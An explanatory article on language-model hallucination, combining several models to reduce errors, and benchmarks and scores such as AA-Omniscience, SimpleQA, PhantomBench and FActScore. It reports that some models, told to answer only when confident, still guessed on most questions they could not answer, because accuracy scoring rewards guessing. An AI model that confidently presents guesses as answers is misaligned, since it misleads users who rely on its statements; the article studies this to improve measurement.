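# Multi-model collaboration and the factual reliability of language models, and how hallucination is measured

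## What is a hallucination, and why might several models make fewer of them?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large collection of text to continue a given piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer most questions fluently, but some of those answers are false. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. One proposed remedy is to ask several models the same question and combine their answers, in the hope that the others will not repeat one model's mistake.

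### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) puts one token at roughly three quarters of an English word. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. This process does not include looking up facts. Many assistants can also search the web or read documents, but a model that retrieves a source can still misread it, as Sharpton and colleagues point out.

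A model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same question. For example, the Forth Bridge, the railway bridge near Edinburgh, opened in 1890. If a model asked for the year gives 1890 a probability of 60%, 1889 a probability of 25% and 1887 a probability of 15%, two runs will produce different answers more than half the time. (These numbers are invented and treat each year as a single token.)

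A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. Answers often vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes most of this variation to changes in server load. The load determines how many requests the server processes together, which can change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, and the resulting small differences can change the output. Even a repeatable answer can be false. If the model's most probable year were 1889, temperature zero would produce 1889 nearly every time, whether or not it was correct.

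In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. OpenAI's summary of the research for general readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), contrasts such facts with spelling, which follows patterns that a model can learn from text. Nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday, but a model that has not learned the date can still produce a date.

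### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's summary defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". A slightly wider definition, which also includes plausible statements that have no support, fits more of the research.

Researchers use the term "hallucination" inconsistently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with the word in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

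The distinction matters because a model can also abstain, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI sorts responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. For the bridge question, 1890 is accurate, 1887 is an error and "I don't know" is an abstention. An abstention is not a hallucination, but it doesn't help someone who needs the date. Models often guess instead, partly because most tests give no credit for abstaining. Hedged answers ("I'm not sure, perhaps 1887") are harder to classify. Kim and colleagues group them with abstentions because the hedge signals to the reader that the answer may be wrong.

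To call a statement false or unsupported, evaluators need something to check it against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every evaluation should state this reference explicitly, whether it is a body of knowledge or a particular document. Most work measures either factuality, which is a statement's agreement with established knowledge about the world, or faithfulness, which is its agreement with a source text given to the model. Early research on text generation used "hallucination" for failures of faithfulness, and its use for factual errors spread with large language models.

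A response can be factually correct without being faithful to its source, and vice versa. If a model without a source document says the Forth Bridge opened in 1887, it makes a factuality error, because the bridge opened in 1890. If a user asks for a summary of a tourist leaflet that misprints the year as 1889, a summary that repeats 1889 is faithful to the leaflet but false. A test that scores only faithfulness would penalise a summary that gives the correct year, so to interpret a score, readers need to know which reference the graders used.

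Hallucinations can also be divided into claims that a reference refutes and claims that nobody can check. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, call the first kind factual contradiction and the second factual fabrication. "The bridge opened in 1887" is a contradiction if an encyclopedia gives a different date. "A riveter on the north tower whistled the same hymn every morning" is a fabrication if no record supports it or rules it out. Fabrications are hard to score, because a grader who counts only refuted claims as errors will miss them all.

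Older papers make a similar distinction for source texts, using the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the input, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that the input neither supports nor refutes. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" more broadly, for statements that contradict the training data or external reality. The plainer words "contradiction" and "fabrication" are less ambiguous.

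### Why other models might not repeat the mistake

In the MIT News article *Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models*, Gordon (2023) introduced the idea of multi-model collaboration with the proverb that two heads are better than one. Jang and colleagues state the intuition more exactly, saying that errors differ from model to model and agreement filters them out.

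In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and no two agreed. The paper uses this example for another purpose, but it also shows how comparing models' answers can help. A reader might well believe any one of these answers alone, but seeing all three gives them a reason to doubt each.

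Suppose three models each have the invented odds from above (60% for 1890, 25% for 1889 and 15% for 1887), and their errors are independent. If the system gives a year only when at least two models produce it, and otherwise abstains, it will be right about 65% of the time and wrong about 22%. A single model would be right 60% of the time and wrong 40%. The system helps mostly by withholding wrong answers, and much less by adding right ones. Two models should give the same wrong answer even more rarely when wrong answers scatter over hundreds of possibilities, as with birthdays.

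The argument needs two conditions, and the first is that the models make different errors. If all three models learned 1889 from the same mistaken web page, they will agree on it, and the vote will make the mistake look better supported. In the extreme case, where the models always give the same answer, the system is right 60% of the time, just as one model was. How far real models share their errors has to be measured.

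The other condition is that the system can recognise the right answer among the candidates. Suppose the three models return 1890, 1889 and 1887, and one of them is right. Counting votes cannot identify the right answer, and a rule that requires agreement may even discard it. In one of the systems that Jang and colleagues built, a moderator keeps only the conclusions that at least two of three agents support, so it would discard a correct year that only one agent gave. The system needs some other way to tell the candidates apart, such as a source document, a decisive argument or a checker that is reliable on this kind of question.

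People already rely on this intuition at work. Woollacott's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (2026), a November report for the technology news site IT Pro, describes research by the firm GWI on UK business leaders who use one AI to fact-check another. AI was an everyday tool for 81% of the leaders, and 56% had relied on AI output for an important decision and later found that the output was false or misleading. Databox's *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026) is a small survey by a company that sells analytics software. Of just over 100 business users, 37% had put the same question to a different AI in the previous 30 days, while 23% had recalculated the figures from the source data. Sharpton and colleagues treat agreement between models as weak evidence, but they recommend cross-checking to scientists for high-stakes outputs, mainly because a disagreement shows which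 claims to verify.

### Four ways of combining models

Suppose now that models A and B answer 1890 and model C answers 1887.

In voting, each model answers separately and a program picks the most common answer. If two models answer 1890 and a third answers differently, the program picks 1890. The models never see each other's work, so a good reason for the minority answer can't change the result.

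In debate, each model receives the others' answers and reasoning and then revises its own answer, usually over several rounds, until a vote or another model decides the final answer. Model A might point out that 1887 is the year the second Tay Bridge opened, and C might then switch to 1890. But A might instead switch to 1887 if C argues more persuasively.

In merging, another model reads all the candidate answers and writes a new one. This suits long answers, which vary too much to be counted as votes. For a short history of the bridge, the merging model could take the year from A and the engineers' names from B, and leave out C's mention of a whistling riveter.

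In checking, one model answers and another examines the answer. If C answers 1887, the checker may correct the year, reject the answer so that the system tries again or abstains, or wrongly approve it. The system's ability to recognise a right answer depends almost entirely on the checker.

Real systems mix these. Jang and colleagues' debate system, for example, ends with a model that merges the debaters' positions into one answer.

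### Different models, or copies of one

A multi-model system combines the outputs of two or more different models, while a same-model system combines several copies or samples of one. The usual label, "multi-agent", covers both, and much of the literature under it uses copies. Gordon wrote of "multiple AI systems" that discuss and argue with each other, while Jang and colleagues describe the original debate method as several instances of a model criticising one another's reasoning. Their own clinical study also uses the same model for every agent, and the agents differ only in their instructions and in what each one reads.

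Whether copies can help depends on what kind of error the model makes. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, distinguish arbitrary errors from consistent ones. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions may sometimes name the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Asking again can expose this kind of arbitrary error. But a model that learned a common misconception from its training data will tend to repeat it, and so will its copies.

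The simplest same-model system is self-consistency, which samples one model several times and takes the most common answer. With enough samples, that will be the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. Voting therefore helps when the model's most probable answer is the correct one, 1890. If the model instead gave 1889 a probability of 60% and 1890 only 25%, the chance of getting 1890 in at least two of three samples would be about 16%, lower than the 25% chance with a single sample. A different model might put 1890 first, which is the main reason to expect more from a multi-model system. This possibility makes such systems worth testing but doesn't guarantee that they will do better, because different companies train their models on much of the same public text.

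Farquhar and colleagues call the arbitrary errors confabulations. Kim and colleagues use the same word for nearly the opposite, an error that persists under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try. If an equivalent prompt produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. They add that an error can move from the persistent group to the recoverable one as researchers try more prompts, but not back. A model that keeps getting a fact wrong may therefore still get it right with a wording that researchers haven't tried.

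### Judge models and matched budgets

Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model that grades answers or claims. Jang and colleagues used one to split each piece of written reasoning into single claims and mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable against reference texts. A judge is separate from the system being tested, unlike a checker, which is part of that system and can change its answer. Judges make mistakes, so Jang and colleagues also labelled samples of the claims by hand and compared the judge's labels with their own.

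The other complication is that the systems use different amounts of computation. In the layered system that Jang and colleagues tested, three agents propose answers, three more write new answers after reading the proposals, and one last agent writes the final version. That takes seven model calls, while a model working alone takes one. If the layered system does better, the cause may be the exchange between agents or simply the extra attempts. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving each system the same budget of samples, tokens or computation, for example by letting the lone model answer seven times and taking a vote. Matching the number of samples is only roughly fair, because the later agents in the layered system also have to read everything the earlier ones wrote, so that system can still use more tokens.

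## How is hallucination measured when the answer is short?

The simplest tests of hallucination use questions with one short answer, such as a date, a name or a number. A grader only has to compare each reply with the known answer, whereas a long answer contains many claims that each need checking. Researchers can turn the grades into a score in several ways, and their choice can decide which model looks most reliable.

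### How graders sort the replies

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a short-answer test called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. A program built on a language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the revision specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team also tested the questions on models from several companies to make sure the final set was hard enough.

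Models take the test without web search or documents, so it measures what they can recall. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

A judge model then sorts each reply into one of four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, the answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, and "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough. "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention. Jackson and colleagues chose a Gemini model as the judge because its grades agreed with human grades more closely than those of three other models.

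### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

Write c for the number of correct answers, p for partially correct ones, i for incorrect ones and a for abstentions. The test has three main scores:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a), the share of all questions that the model answers correctly
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a), the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer
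- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A model with as many wrong answers as correct ones scores 0, and so does a model that never answers.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) that the model had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 57 correctly and 37 wrongly (86% of the remaining 43), and abstained or was partially correct on the other 6. Its net score was therefore 57 − 37 = 20, which matches the figure on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard at the time.

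Working backwards through the same arithmetic from the published hallucination rates and net scores gives the results for its two main rivals. The counts below are per 100 questions and don't always add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% | 33 |
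| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36% | 26 |

Of the three models, GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, Claude Opus 4.7 the lowest hallucination rate and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the highest net score. GPT-5.5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Gemini did, but it nearly always guessed on the rest instead of declining to answer.

### What a low hallucination rate can hide

Later in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. The next lowest rate was 12%. MiniCPM5-1B is tiny by current standards, with about one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

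A rate of 1% shows that the model rarely gave a wrong answer, but it is compatible with almost any level of knowledge. A model that answers 20 of 1,000 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains from 970, has a hallucination rate of 10/980, or about 1%. A model that answers 600 correctly and 4 wrongly, and abstains from 396, also has a rate of 1% (4/400). A small model can reach a very low rate by abstaining from nearly everything, and a model that never answers has a rate of zero.

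The net score gives less credit for this strategy, but a score of zero can still rank well if few models score above it. When Jackson and colleagues published their first results, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best reached 4.8. A model that abstained from every question would have scored zero and come fourth. No real model came close to abstaining that often, and even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

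The hallucination rate also depends on how many questions a model gets right, because the denominator excludes correct answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku, in the 2025 results, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in 2026, each gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, but Haiku's hallucination rate was 26% and Gemini's was 50%. Haiku's rate was lower because it answered only 16% of the questions correctly, which left a larger denominator.

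Adding a second model can raise a system's hallucination rate without adding any wrong answers. Suppose a single model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains from 40. A second model then correctly answers 20 of the questions on which the first abstained. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, and the net score (right answers minus wrong ones) doubles from 20 to 40. But the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions not answered correctly, rises from 33% (20 of 60) to 50% (20 of 40).

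Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the new version leaves out questions that no longer distinguished models because they had become too easy, which is why most models score lower on it. The new version has 3,000 questions, some public and some private. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that seeing the public questions in training raised models' scores.

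In the first weeks of the new version, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly. It scored higher than Fable 5.1 because it gave far fewer wrong answers, even though it gave fewer correct ones. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

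Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%. Because the hallucination rate's denominator shrinks with each additional correct answer, replacing an abstention with a correct answer can lower a model's score. For a model with 68 correct answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, one such replacement adds 0.10 points to the index for accuracy but subtracts 0.11 for hallucination.

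### Why pretraining leaves errors on rare facts

GPT-5.5 guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer, even though the instructions advised against it. Kalai and colleagues attribute such guessing to how models first learn from text and how developers score them afterwards.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to give each piece of text a probability that reflects how often such text occurs. Kalai and colleagues show that a model would learn to produce falsehoods even if every statement in its training text were true.

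Their proof compares writing true statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Take a collection in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text, and are therefore true, while the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can sort this collection with a simple rule, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The theorem connects the mistakes of this rule to the falsehoods the model writes:

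error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures calibration, or how well the model's probabilities match real frequencies. It is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

The rule can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a falsehood, the model writes that falsehood with a probability of more than 1/|E|. Each falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the collection, so the model writes these falsehoods at least twice as often as the rule wrongly accepts them. If the rule rejects a true statement, the model has given that statement too little probability. A calibrated model writes low-probability statements, taken together, about as often as they occur in real text. The true ones account for too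 little of that probability, so falsehoods make up the rest.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, nothing in that text distinguishes the true date from the 364 false ones. The rule then sorts dates badly, so the bound implies that the model will also write false dates. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete bound. The hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

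Facts that appear only once indicate how many facts are missing altogether. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample. If many people's birthdays each appear only once, such as in an obituary, many others probably don't appear at all. Country capitals appear many times, so the bound allows a model to get them all right, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support this relationship.

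Some errors have causes other than missing facts. Models have often invented references, even though publications usually leave many traces online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. Models also miscount letters. In Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models represent such questions poorly because they process tokens rather than letters.

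The theorem doesn't prove that chatbots must hallucinate. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it fits the training text badly, so pretraining won't produce it. Later training can move a model toward answering "I don't know" by making it less calibrated in this sense, and Kalai and colleagues think it should.

The definition of a fact also limits what the theory covers. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, examines an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala that has no separate notion of truth. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is true. The newer theorem avoids this by assuming that statements are already divided into valid and false ones.

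### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scores work against developers' efforts to reduce hallucinations after pretraining. Under accuracy scoring, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average if it guesses and nothing if it abstains. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model that admits its uncertainty will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

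Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for abstaining. WildBench's judge models grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with some hallucinations earns 5 or 6. Developers use such benchmarks to choose between models and training methods, so a method that reduces hallucination can appear to make a model worse.

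SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Its grader sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted, but companies often report only the accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained from 2.6%. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained from 63.2%. Although o4-mini has the higher accuracy, it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, is about −56, compared with about −5 for GPT-5-mini.

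### Error penalties and open rubrics

The long-established remedy is to take away points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability q of being right gains q − L(1 − q) on average by answering. This is positive only when q is greater than L/(1 + L), so the penalty sets a confidence threshold:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more likely to be right than |
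|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. No single threshold suits every use. As Kalai and colleagues note, a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about how much weight an elevator can carry.

A model also can't adjust to a penalty that isn't in its prompt. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which include the scoring rule in the question itself. The rule might be that a wrong answer loses one point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Or it might be that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

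The order of the two OpenAI models reversed when the prompt stated the rule and told them to guess. GPT-5-mini then answered 21.8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had been less accurate in the ordinary test because it was more willing to abstain, not because it knew less.

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would make a method for reducing hallucinations look worthwhile. The method uses a single model, which answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains. The table shows results per 100 SimpleQA questions with and without this check. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

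| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Net score with the penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The check removed many wrong answers but also some correct ones. A developer who considered only accuracy would reject it for all four models but would adopt it based on net score. Much of the gain was possible without the check. Stating the penalty alone raised Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22, almost exactly as much as the check did.

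At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the penalty. They would have done better by abstaining from every question, so they were still overconfident.

The method also scored higher under open rubrics with no penalty for wrong answers, but only by one or two points of accuracy. Abstaining has no benefit in that setting, so the method was changed to have the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The experiment also doesn't match the number of model calls, because the checked system needs three per question and the plain model needs one.

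The experiment supports the claim that scoring rules affect which methods look good. It doesn't show that developers would build more reliable models if benchmarks changed, since nobody trained a model on the new scores. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so tests without a stated rule are closer to everyday use. They add that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstained has no category for a useful hedge such as "I would guess 1890".

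### Misconceptions and invented things

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA mostly test obscure facts. TruthfulQA, an older test released in 2021 by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods that it may have learned from human writing. One of its 817 questions asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. Truthfulness and informativeness are scored separately, because a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by replying "I have no comment" to every question.

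TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Its questions and answers have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training. Researchers also found in 2025 that a simple program could usually pick the right answer in the multiple-choice version without seeing the question, using patterns in the answer options.

Another approach is to ask about things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, created more than 60,000 invented terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and a pattern from conference titles produced "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded anything that appeared in a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text, though a few of the remaining names may refer to something real. Graders don't need a correct answer for each question, because any reply that treats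 the invented thing as real is a hallucination.

The wording of the question made a large difference. Six small, widely used models failed to abstain 16% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, but 33% of the time when asked what it meant. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on invented terms, the rates were 3% and 35%. Models that could recognise a made-up term often described it anyway when the question assumed it existed.

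Larger and more specialised models weren't always better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 hallucinated more than the 14-billion version on every type of question. A model trained for legal work failed to abstain on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it was based on. But a medical version of Gemma did much better than the general one, at 47% compared with 90%. All of these models predate the current generation, so the figures are better evidence about the method than about today's best systems.

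Questions about invented concepts can stand in for questions about rare ones. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented, rare and common concepts. Abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare ones, but at 0.32 with abstention on common ones. This fits the argument that models hallucinate most about facts that appear rarely or never in their training data.

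The test gives a perfect score to a model that abstains from everything, and the three models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common, real ones. The test also misses hallucinations within abstentions. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false or invented information about related topics in 11.

### Why two tests can rank the same models differently

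The term "hallucination rate" often means different things in different tests. AA-Omniscience divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues use the term for wrong answers as a share of all questions, and PhantomBench uses it for the share of all questions on which the model fails to abstain. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a rate of 50% by the AA-Omniscience definition and Claude Opus 4.7 has 36%, but their wrong answers are nearly equal as a share of all questions, at 22% and 20%.

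Some tests instead report calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues argue that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that was always wrong but always stated 0% confidence would have no calibration error.

Instructions can also change how models rank, as they did for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on the same questions. Models taking AA-Omniscience are told that abstaining is better than being wrong, while the standard SimpleQA prompt includes nothing about scoring. A model that follows such instructions closely may therefore do well on AA-Omniscience and look less accurate on SimpleQA.

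The choice of questions also affects how models rank. Abstaining is always right on PhantomBench, so the most cautious model wins, whereas every question on AA-Omniscience has an answer, and a model that abstains misses points whenever its answer would have been right. Revising a test can also change the ranking. Before the October revision of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. After the revision, most models' scores fell, but Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5.1 third with 46, and GPT-6 Astra was no longer in the top three.

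## How is hallucination measured in long answers and summaries?

Evaluators split a long answer into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements, and grade each claim separately. A short answer is usually right, wrong or missing, but a biography or summary can be right in one clause and wrong in the next. Even a sentence is often too large a unit to grade. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 separate facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it didn't.

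### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Suppose a model gives this answer: "The Forth Bridge opened in 1887. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it. Baker, who co-designed it, knew a riveter who whistled the same hymn every morning."

A language model first splits the text into claims. Its instructions have to be detailed, because small choices change the number of claims. The prompt in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) requires each claim to make sense alone, without words such as "this" or "that". It also rules out overlapping claims and any information that the answer doesn't state. For the bridge answer, the result might be:

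1. The Forth Bridge opened in 1887.
2. John Fowler designed the Forth Bridge.
3. Benjamin Baker designed the Forth Bridge.
4. Benjamin Baker co-designed the Forth Bridge.
5. Benjamin Baker knew a riveter who whistled the same hymn every morning.

The splitter has replaced "it" with "the Forth Bridge", because a grader who sees only "Fowler designed it" can't check the claim. The fourth claim repeats the third, so a careful evaluator deletes it. A program then searches for evidence in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or on the web, and a judge model compares each claim with the passages found. Here the evidence contradicts the date, supports both designers and doesn't mention the riveter's whistling. The answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that are supported, which here is two of the remaining four, or 50%.

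Splitting the same answer into claims differently would change its score. If the splitter leaves the duplicate in, precision rises to 60% (3 of 5). If it removes the duplicate and puts both designers into one claim, precision falls to 33% (1 of 3).

Real evaluators also miss duplicates. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of training models to be more factual and examined the scoring. In one biography, the evaluator counted "a community leader" and "an community leader" as two supported claims about the same woman.

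### FActScore, SAFE and their successors

Min and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this method, FActScore. For a single answer y, the score is the factual precision:

f(y) = number of claims in y that the source supports / number of claims in y

A model's FActScore is the average share of claims in its answers that the source supports, taken over all the prompts it answers. Human annotators split model-written biographies of 183 people into separate claims and checked them against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so the researchers also built an automatic version, in which a program retrieves Wikipedia passages and a model judges each claim.

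The average leaves out prompts on which a model abstains, and it doesn't account for how many claims an answer contains. Two small models from 2023, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored around 40%, although Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 claims and Vicuna's 46. Min and colleagues recommended publishing the abstention rate and the number of claims with the score.

In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues released LongFact, a set of prompts for long answers on many subjects besides people, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, discards claims that are irrelevant to the question, and by default runs five searches for each remaining claim.

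*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why the wider search helps. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly said that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore marked the claim as unsupported because it checked only Flaherty's Wikipedia page. SAFE's searches are slow, however. Evaluating one answer took about 28 minutes and cost $0.49.

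Newer evaluators try to keep the wider search but use fewer steps. Zhao and colleagues' method, BAFE, looks in Wikipedia first and runs one web search for each claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. VeriScore, which Amatya and colleagues used, extracts only verifiable claims and reads the surrounding sentences as it does so, so it needs no separate rewriting step. *ElementCheck* (2026) also describes VeriFastScore, a small model trained to extract and verify all the claims in roughly one pass, and FaStFact, which saves searches by first checking how confident the judge already is about a claim.

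### Precision, recall and F1@K

Most of these evaluators measure precision, as *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) points out. Precision alone favours answers with a few safe claims. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

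To measure what an answer leaves out, evaluators would ideally compare it with a list of everything it should contain, but for most questions nobody has such a list. Wei and colleagues used a target number of supported claims, K, as a substitute. For an answer with T claims, of which S are supported:

- precision: P = S / T
- recall at K: R = min(1, S / K)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so an answer scores well only if both are high.

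Suppose answer A has 9 supported claims out of 10, and answer B has 32 out of 40.

| | Precision | Recall at K = 8 | F1@8 | Recall at K = 32 | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Answer B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

A scores higher at K = 8 and B scores higher at K = 32. When an answer has fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K), so for any K above 9, A's score is 18 / (10 + K), which falls below B's score at K = 11. Choosing K means judging how much detail a good answer should contain. B has more than three times as many supported claims as A, but it has eight unsupported claims to A's one, which matters to a reader who might act on any of them.

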